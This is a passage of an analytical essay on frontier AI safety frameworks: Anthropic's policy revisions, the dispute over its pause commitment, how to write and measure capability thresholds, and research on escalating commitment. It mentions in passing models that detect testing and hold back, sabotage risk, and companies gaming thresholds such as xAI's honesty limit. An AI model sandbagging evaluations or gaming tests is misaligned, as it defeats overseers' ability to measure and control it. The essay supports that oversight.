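Anthropic also admitted several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late and changed a test without updating the policy that named it. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

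Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This could look like an eroding goal, although accommodating a three-day delay would hardly have required three more months. Anthropic argued more convincingly that the short interval had rushed its testers. Fewer, more thorough evaluations can be safer if models change slowly, but a dangerous capability may go unnoticed for longer.

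Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

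### Version 3.0 and the policy since

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for a strong argument that each kind of catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic hopes to meet them but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

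What remains of the pause commitment depends on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
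| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that its risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which some developers have weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The actual condition is easier to escape, even without a competitor's release, because the commitment for a company in the lead applies only if Anthropic has clear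 evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

Anthropic must still meet certain conditions if it justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. Its board must approve the decision, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. In Lohmann's terms, these requirements are override costs. The costs are mainly to management's time and the company's reputation, and they may be small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

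In April, version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress, rather than the productivity of researchers, and that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and gave it a say over the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording covered a model that could significantly help a capable team. The new wording covers a model that could replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

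Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The policy keeps the commitments that depend on what competitors do and the statement that Anthropic cannot follow the industry recommendations alone. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was already considering another update in the autumn to preserve human control over the development of new models.

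### The dispute over dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic's main public reason was a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can do less safety research. In remarks to TIME quoted by Semafor, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said more bluntly that he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

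Karnofsky gave a different reason, writing that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes in developers' safety policies, quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgment under this pressure.

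Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argued that it had broken important promises and made future agreements between developers and governments harder. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this harm, since people who joined or supported the company because of the promise cannot take back what they have already given.

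Gallagher argued that outsiders had foreseen the change. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on their returns. She also criticised Anthropic for responding to a new California law with a separate, much less detailed document instead of its main policy, so that only vague promises were legally binding and the detailed ones were voluntary.

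The collective action argument is serious, but it does not fully explain the timing. The old policy already allowed an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards, so Anthropic could have waited and used it. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. One advantage of changing a rule before it applies is that nobody is yet trying to get a particular model past it. Changing it early also spares the company from having to show that it has met the conditions for an exception.

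The behaviour of competitors was not new evidence either, since Anthropic had anticipated it in the original policy. Experience since 2023 gives Anthropic a better case. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its reasons, the company thought that the policy had encouraged other developers and lawmakers to adopt safety frameworks, but that it had not produced agreement about how dangerous the models were, and that governments had acted slowly. A threshold is harder to defend if experts cannot agree whether a model has crossed it, and a pause achieves less if no government will make competitors pause too.

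The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* accepted some of this but concluded that the power to stop should not belong only to the company that benefits from continuing. It conceded that a hard stop might be too brittle for a technology whose capabilities emerge unevenly, and that outside bodies might not yet have the skill to run one. Amodei also came to favour legal limits that would apply to every leading developer. Both sides therefore agree that one company's promise is not enough, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept its promise until something stronger existed.

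### Whether a costly rule corrupts measurement

Karnofsky's argument becomes clearer if the team in the earlier example can misreport its results. For the valuable release, B was 200, H was 100 and the team saw a gain of 150. Suppose the team would now lose 160 by overriding the rule, but only 60, in effort and risk of exposure, by choosing a weak test that puts the model below the threshold. The team will choose the weak test, and the records will show no override. Once the loss from overriding exceeds 60, raising it further adds no restraint and only leads the team to hide exceptions it would otherwise have made openly.

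In the same example, the team would obey the rule if outside evaluators made misreporting cost 200. Pressure on measurement is therefore a reason to make measurement independent as well as to soften the rule. Anthropic did some of both, since version 3.0 also introduced outside reviews of its risk reports. But it requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

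There is little direct evidence that the old rule distorted Anthropic's measurements. Karnofsky reported pressure but denied that it had led to a bad decision. He was arguing for the new policy, though admitting to the pressure did not flatter the company. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. This could have been sensible caution, or a way to meet most of the requirement without saying that the model had crossed the threshold.

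xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more precise rule. It pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model with a score of 71.9% and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%. Perhaps the company had trained that model to be more honest in order to meet the limit, in which case the rule worked. The score alone cannot show this, but it is a good reason to ask how many versions of the model and the test xAI tried.

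Events in November 2026 offer a rough test of Karnofsky's claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

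Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

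Karnofsky's argument would predict this, because a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when the admission does not force it to stop. But there are other explanations. Misleading investors in a share filing can bring legal penalties, and METR had just published an assessment that would have made a denial awkward. The models may also have improved. If METR is right about July, Anthropic did not recognise the crossing quickly even under the softer rule.

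### Whether the softer policy still binds

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed a useful test of such a policy. If another developer adopted the policy and put someone who dismisses the risks in charge of it, a good policy would still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. Bowman named the test after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of the dangers.

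Under version 3.0, the sceptic would have to publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted version with most staff. An outside reviewer would check about once a year whether the company had followed its procedures. But the sceptic could easily avoid a delay by deciding that the evidence of a lead was unclear. The policy is therefore better at making failures visible than at preventing them. Even making them visible depends partly on the sceptic's candour, because the company writes the reports and the reviewer doesn't assess the quality of its safety decisions.

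Anthropic also sets public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are not firm commitments, but it promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it could not meet it, which directly guards against eroding goals. One goal was for its own testers to get past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results against its biological weapons safeguards.

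This is evidence that a public goal can direct effort inside a company. Even Mowshowitz expected the new policy, the roadmap and the risk reports to have some influence on Anthropic. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident it could reach, graded the result itself and did not give up any release to reach it. The old pause commitment, by contrast, was supposed to work when keeping it would require a large sacrifice.

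Crossing the research threshold in November did not automatically require a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plan at that point is to strengthen security research, monitor its internal AI development more closely, test its models' behaviour and publish the results for outside review. The company delayed training its next model by six weeks that month, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported, but Amodei described this as voluntary, which means the company could also have decided against it. Anthropic would give much better evidence that the softer policy binds it if it missed a roadmap goal, reported the miss openly and refused to lower the goal even though this held up a release.

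## Writing a threshold and measuring against it

Even a firm commitment has no effect if nobody can tell when it applies. If a rule only forbids releasing "dangerous" models, two honest people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether releasing a model would break it, and a company in a hurry can pick the answer that suits it. With a checkable threshold, anyone who has the results will reach the same answer, even if they would prefer a different one.

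### From a worry to a threshold

Suppose a developer worries that criminals could use its model to break into company networks without skilled hackers. The developer first needs a quantity that rises with the danger, and a test that measures it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, for such tests. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model has to reach a protected database in 32 steps across about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The quantity could be the share of runs in which the model completes the whole attack.

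A level such as 20% of runs still cannot be checked, because the result depends on the test conditions. AISI found that models do better on the range with more computing, and that performance had not levelled off even for the best. A developer could therefore put the same model above or below the threshold by choosing the computing budget. The threshold has to specify that budget, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and whether the testers switch off the model's refusals.

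The developer also needs a margin, so that it acts before the measurement reaches the level it considers dangerous. The margin allows for errors in the test and for abilities that the testers failed to draw out. Deadlines set when the testers must run the test, when they must repeat it, and how soon the developer must act on the result. The required action should be something an outsider could confirm, such as "nobody outside the test team may use the model" rather than "we will apply appropriate safeguards".

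### Measuring risk or capability

This example measures a capability, but the concern is harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded, and note that these thresholds can measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Without a common unit, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from biology than from hacking, and spend its safety budget on the wrong risks.

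Capability thresholds are easier to measure against than risk thresholds, because a risk estimate also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, none of which anyone can observe before release. The amount of computing used in training is even easier to measure, but Koessler and her co-authors recommend it only as a first filter for models that need closer study.

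One recommended approach uses a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. The developer first decides how much risk it will accept. It then traces the steps from a capability to the harm it could cause, and finally looks for the level of capability at which the estimated harm exceeds the limit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept $10 million a year in expected damage from hacking with its model. It expects 100 criminal groups to make one attempt each per year, and each success to cause $5 million of damage. Expected damage is $500 million multiplied by the chance of success, so it reaches the limit at a 2% chance. If the developer thinks real attacks succeed a tenth as often as simulated ones, a 2% success rate in the real world corresponds to 20% in simulated attacks.

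With 1,000 groups instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 2% of runs. Showing the calculation doesn't make the guesses more reliable, but it lets others challenge them, which they couldn't do if a developer announced only "20%". Koessler and her co-authors also found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

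### How developers word their frameworks

Few safety frameworks come close to this level of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

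Numerical standards were especially rare. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum acceptable success rate for attempts to trick the model.

The assessors also found that most developers used discretionary wording for their most important commitments, including the commitment to pause. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has kept its commitment whether or not it pauses. Some wording had become weaker between versions. xAI's February 2025 draft set out what the company "would" do, but its August version mostly used "may". Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research originally gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next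 version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying the size of the increase or the baseline period.

Many developers also promised to work out their safeguards later. Anthropic described its security measures for less capable models in detail, but gave mostly broad goals for the next level and no security standard for the level after that. Stelling and her co-authors accept that this flexibility may be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work. But a developer can set a standard before knowing how to meet it. For example, it could promise that fewer than one in 100 attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed.

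The overall scores warrant some caution, partly because the assessors work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They took their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores measure how closely a document follows that practice, not how dangerous the company is. They also scored companies' documents, not their conduct, and used the version of Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite. Their findings about wording are easier to trust because anyone can check the quotations.

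Vague wording can also make a threshold too strict. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that on a literal reading of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, many models already gave "significant help". It judged Claude Opus 4.7 by the threshold's intended meaning and said it would probably revise the text. This may have been the right judgment about the model, but once a company has to set aside its own wording, outsiders can no longer use that wording to hold it to account.

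### Rewriting a vague clause

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a single threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is the right danger to address, but people could disagree about what "sufficient", "high impact" and "severe" mean. The following version covers part of the same danger and measures computing in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

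| Part | Checkable version (figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of runs in which the model completes a simulated attack on a company network without human help |
| Test | "The Last Ones", run by people who do not work on the product |
| Conditions | Refusals switched off, best available tools, 100 million tokens per run, 20 runs, every run counted |
| Level | 20% of runs |
| Margin | Act at two successes in 20 runs, or 10% |
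| Deadline | Test before anyone outside the research team gains access, then every three months and after each major update; act within two days |
| Action | Restrict the model to the test team until outside testers get past its safeguards in fewer than one in 100 attempts |

If the threshold is two successes in 20 runs, a model with a true success rate of 20% would fall below it about 7% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 5% would reach it about 26% of the time. A developer that finds either figure too high can add more runs or change the number of successes required, but it should do so before the test.

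The new clause is narrower than the old one because it leaves out fraud, attacks on power stations and much else. A developer would need several such clauses, and would still have to judge dangers that none of them covers. The test may also overstate what a model could do against a real company, because nobody defends the simulated network and AISI assumes that the attacker has already got in.

### A common threshold for every developer

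If each company writes its own clause, outsiders still can't easily compare the clauses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed minimum thresholds that every developer could share and a common way to measure them. Any company could still set stricter ones.

For hacking, they begin with expected harm. They divide cybercrime into types and estimate three things for each:

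expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × damage per success

For one kind of password theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. They repeat the calculation for attackers with AI, subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer shares the model. The factor is one for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for a model with restricted access, and can be higher for one that anyone can download and alter.

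By this method, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to existing cybercrime damage of $500 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations. Existing damage could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they guessed the effect of restricting access and assumed that AI gives defenders no help.

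They therefore base the threshold on a capability. A model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete "The Last Ones" at all with 100 million tokens per run. No model had done so before 2026, so they consider the first success a real change and easier to defend as a threshold than a chosen percentage. The threshold does not depend on the harm estimate, which explains why the change matters.

They require the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the results, to be above zero so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.3%.

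How strict the threshold is depends on the number of runs, which is not specified. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, but a 92% chance in 50. If the threshold required the lower end of the estimated success rate to exceed 2%, a model would need two successes in ten runs to cross it.

One proposed threshold for automated AI research is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. An index combining many tests would measure progress against a fixed past period. If the comparison period kept moving forward, a steady acceleration would raise the trend too and the threshold might never be met, which is another form of the eroding-goals problem.

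The measure was tried on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the company's version of the index in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well short of the fivefold threshold.

Anterola and colleagues treat this common threshold, progress at five times the usual speed for three months, as equivalent to Anthropic's own, which is twice the usual speed for a year. Both give an extra year's worth of progress. But progress at 2.7 times the usual speed for a year would exceed Anthropic's threshold and never meet the common one. A common threshold set at a level every company already accepts may be too weak to restrain any of them.

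They could not set a usable threshold for biological weapons because they found no test that covers the whole path to a weapon, has been validated by outsiders, and still leaves room for models to improve. Their draft for this area lists the measurements needed before a threshold can be set. That is more useful than a precise number without evidence, but it means there is no shared threshold for this danger in the meantime.

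### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two releases in April 2026 illustrate why the researchers want common thresholds. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, which required safeguards, and set up a programme to give trusted users more access. Mythos Preview was at least as capable on the cyber range, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so its hacking ability triggered no such requirement. An earlier version of the policy had listed hacking as a danger but put off choosing a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped it from the list.

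Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, but AISI's own results do not support that pairing. In April, AISI reported three successes for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In later tests, AISI recorded six for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5.

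| Source of the figures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, later tests | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The researchers compared GPT-5.5's earlier result with Mythos Preview's later one. They mention Mythos Preview's earlier three of ten in a note, but not that AISI had tested a different version. Comparing results from different rounds makes the gap look larger than it was in either round of AISI's tests. Even a gap of six to two is weak evidence with so few runs. If two equally capable models had eight successes between them in ten runs each, the split would be at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

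Other tests gave mixed results on which model was stronger. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of turning software flaws into working attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The two models were not equal in every skill, but they were similar enough that different rules for them are hard to justify.

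The main argument still holds with the corrected figures, because both models completed the range at least once and would have crossed the proposed threshold. But the figures do not show that the company with a written rule was more cautious. Axios reported that Anthropic's launch had promised defenders a head start, while Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available. OpenAI's threshold let outsiders know beforehand what the company had to do, whereas Anthropic's caution depended on what it chose to do at the time.

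### Choosing among noisy tests

Chance affects a single model's result as well as comparisons between models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer must act if a model's capability score reaches 50. The model's true score is 52, but the test has a standard error of 5, so about two-thirds of results fall within five points of the true score. The model will then score below 50 on about 34% of tests.

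Now suppose the team runs the test three times and uses the lowest result. The chance that at least one of three independent tests reads below 50 is 72%, even if nobody invents a number or intends to deceive. The chance is the same if the team blames each high score on a technical fault and tests again, stopping when it gets a score below 50 or has run three tests. A team under the kind of pressure to declare models safe that Karnofsky described at Anthropic will easily find explanations for a high score.

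A margin greatly reduces the problem. If the developer acts at 42 instead of 50, one test misses the dangerous model about 2% of the time, and using the lowest of three scores misses it about 7% of the time. But a lower trigger also stops more safe models. The next table shows this for a safe model with a true score of 45.

| Rule | Misses a model at 52 | Stops a model at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| One test, act at 50 | 34% | 16% |
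| Lowest of three, act at 50 | 72% | Under 1% |
| One test, act at 42 | 2% | 73% |
| Lowest of three, act at 42 | 7% | 38% |
| Average of three, act at 46 | 2% | 36% |

A developer that averages three tests and acts at a score of 46 misses as few dangerous models as one that runs a single test and acts at 42, but it stops only half as many safe ones. Better measurement therefore lets a developer keep a smaller margin without taking more risk. A company whose margin stops too many safe models can run more tests instead of moving the threshold.

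The developer has to set its test plan before it sees any results. The plan should give the number of runs, how to combine them, and which faults would justify discarding one. The developer should then report every run and explain why it discarded any. If three runs gave 53, 55 and 49, reporting only the last would put the model below the threshold, while the average of 52.3 puts it above. The developer should act when the combined result reaches the safety margin, before it reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. If a test is found to be faulty after a model has crossed the threshold, changing the test needs a separate procedure.

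Averaging only removes errors that differ from run to run. If a model detects that it is being tested and holds back, or if the testers give it poor tools, every run will score too low, and so will the average. The margin should therefore be larger than the spread of the results alone would suggest.

Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models helped people write protocols relevant to biological weapons, and had set a doubling of performance as the warning level. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. A result of 1.97 therefore gives little reason to believe that the true figure was below two. A trigger of 1.8, for example, would have required action for both models and avoided any argument over the remaining 0.03.

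### Aiming just below the line

An exact threshold has an obvious drawback, because it tells a team how far it can go. The best example is xAI's 50% limit on the honesty test MASK, which a later model met with a score of 49%. The same framework, of August 2025, also required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. These were among the few numerical limits in any framework at the time. (The company published xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December.)

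The later model was Grok 4.1, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) presents the company's tests of it as following the August framework. A second version of the model lied 46% of the time, but its predecessor, Grok 4, lied only 43% of the time, according to The Decoder. The version that scored 49%, one point inside the limit, was therefore less honest than Grok 4, which makes it less likely that xAI had improved the model's honesty to comply. The figures don't prove that xAI aimed for 49%, but the limit gave the company no reason to stop the decline in honesty earlier.

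The limit may also have measured the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model escaping control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that xAI had not tied its limits to specific routes to harm or to any safeguards. A precise limit on a poorly chosen measure can be worse than a vague limit, because a company can meet it and appear safe.

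Still, a developer can legitimately get below a threshold by removing dangerous knowledge from a model until it really can't help a novice. A team games the threshold if it lowers the score without reducing the danger, for instance by training the model on the test. Questions that the product team has never seen help to tell these apart, since a real reduction in capability should show up on them too. OpenAI's new set of recent software flaws for Astra served a similar purpose, although there the worry was that the score was too high.

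A margin also limits what a team can gain by understating a score. Suppose the developer fears a score of 50 and sets the trigger at 42. A team that shaves four points off the score can get a model with a true score of 45 through, but that model is still below 50. A team willing to shave off ten points could get a model with a true score of 51 through, so the developer still needs fresh tests.

Replacing one threshold with several smaller steps reduces the temptation further. The invented developer described earlier would lose $200 million if its model needed ten more weeks of safeguards. If a single threshold requires all ten weeks, the point that takes the model over it costs the company $200 million. If five thresholds at rising scores each require two more weeks, no single point costs more than $40 million. Anterola and colleagues also suggest a series of thresholds for hacking, from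 completing a simulated attack to breaking into well-defended systems, though mainly to distinguish between different abilities.

When a threshold is vague, a team can shape its argument that a model gives no "meaningful uplift" just as it can shape a score, and this is harder to notice because there is no 49% next to a limit of 50%. A developer can get some protection from both kinds of wording by pairing an exact threshold with a broader clause. A score above the threshold would always trigger restrictions, whatever the developer's judgment. Under the broader clause, the developer could also use its judgment to restrict a model that scores just below the threshold or is dangerous in a way the test misses.

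## Who decides, and who can stop a release

Someone has to apply a threshold, whether its wording is exact or broad. The people who know a model best are usually those who built it, and they have strong reasons to want it released. Since the late 1970s, researchers have studied how people who backed a project decide whether to continue it after bad news. Most of their experiments concern business investments, where the risk is losing money rather than harming the public, but they still help show who is likely to act on a disappointing result.

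### Experiments on failing projects

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared six techniques for making people respond to evidence that an investment was failing. Participants made an initial investment, received bad results and then decided how much more to commit. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, lists the techniques and their effects.

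| Technique | Less commitment after bad results? |
|---|---|
| Participants set minimum targets and would change policy if they missed them | Yes |
| Researchers told participants they would be judged on how well they made the decision | Yes |
| Researchers eased participants' worries about having to justify themselves | Yes |
| Participants listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No |
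| Researchers told participants that their decisions revealed their ability | No |
| Researchers told participants they would be judged on how their first investment turned out | No, commitment rose |

The minimum targets worked much like a safety threshold, because participants stated beforehand what result would make them change course. Listing pros and cons did not help, which is a concern for companies that rely on long discussion to catch mistakes. Judging participants on the outcome of their first decision made them less likely to change course. Similarly, a manager who will take the blame for a failed launch has a reason to keep going in the hope that it recovers.

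Part of this result may not hold up. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021). They tested the two kinds of accountability, but not minimum targets, and could not reproduce the original effects despite following the original materials and procedure as closely as they could.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reported less encouraging results for limits that people set for themselves. Senior executives did an exercise in which a newly launched product performed badly. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) later reported that between 45% and 100% of the managers kept the product, depending on the version of the exercise. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information about whether to continue chose to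 stop.

The researchers then tested five remedies. Two gave managers better information, stressing either the uncertainty or what the money could earn elsewhere. Neither helped much, because managers interpreted the figures to make the product look more successful than it was. Asking managers to write their own stopping rule at launch also did little, and some ignored the rule they had written. Managers did better with a stopping rule someone else had set in advance. Handing the decision to a new person worked slightly better still, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

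The two studies seem to disagree about self-imposed limits. Boulding and his colleagues thought the managers they studied had struggled to choose a good stopping point because the market in the exercise was complicated. If so, a self-imposed limit may work for a simple investment but not for a complicated one. Deciding whether to release an AI model is complicated, so a developer would be wise to have people outside the product team set its thresholds.

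Better information can lead people to cut their investment in a struggling strategy more sharply. In an experiment by Pala and colleagues, business students supported a discount strategy for a supermarket chain and then learned that it was performing poorly. Students with no further help cut their average investment from about €774,000 to €624,000. Those who also received a diagram of how the important factors affected one another cut theirs from €760,000 to €433,000. A plain list of the factors had about the same effect as the diagram. But the exercise had no correct answer, so larger cuts were not necessarily better decisions.

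Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports changing the decision-maker. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

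### Why a new decision-maker helps

The usual explanation for escalation is that people want to justify a choice they made in public. Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested this against a simpler explanation, that people who start with a high opinion of a project give too little weight to bad news about it.

The participants were business students and mid-level managers, who considered whether a company should spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for lorries. Some made the launch decision themselves and became responsible for the product. The others only gave anonymous opinions. Their boss then made the decision, and they spent two years on a different project. All of them then learned that the valve had won fewer customers than expected because of a production fault that nobody could correct. Selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing was expected to earn, but 68 of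 the 130 participants in the final analysis chose to continue.

Participants who thought highly of the valve at the start judged the later sales figures too favourably. They also gave more weight to news they saw as good. Then they let their original opinion influence the overall judgment again, in effect counting it twice.

Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a product will succeed, then reads a report that is four times as likely if the product is failing as if it is succeeding. The manager's confidence should fall to 50%. Counting the original optimism a second time would cancel the report's effect and return the manager's confidence to 80%.

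Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, they estimated that having made the launch decision more than doubled the odds of continuing, but the effect was not statistically significant. They concluded that such involvement was not the driving force. The study gives good evidence that prior beliefs matter, but its estimate is too uncertain to be more than weak evidence that personal responsibility doesn't.

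An executive from another department of an AI developer may share the team's optimism, even if she made none of its decisions, because she has spent months hearing how safe the next model will be. She would do better to read the test results and write down her own conclusion before seeing the team's recommendation. An embedded evaluator could do the same.

A newcomer also knows less about the project, and changing the decision-maker isn't always best. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first stage of a project as a real option, a payment for the right to continue later if events go well. In several studies, people who had seen the project this way took bad news at the next stage more seriously, and keeping the same decision-maker then reduced escalation. A developer could similarly treat approval to train a model as approval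 only to train it and find out what it can do, without presuming that a release will follow.

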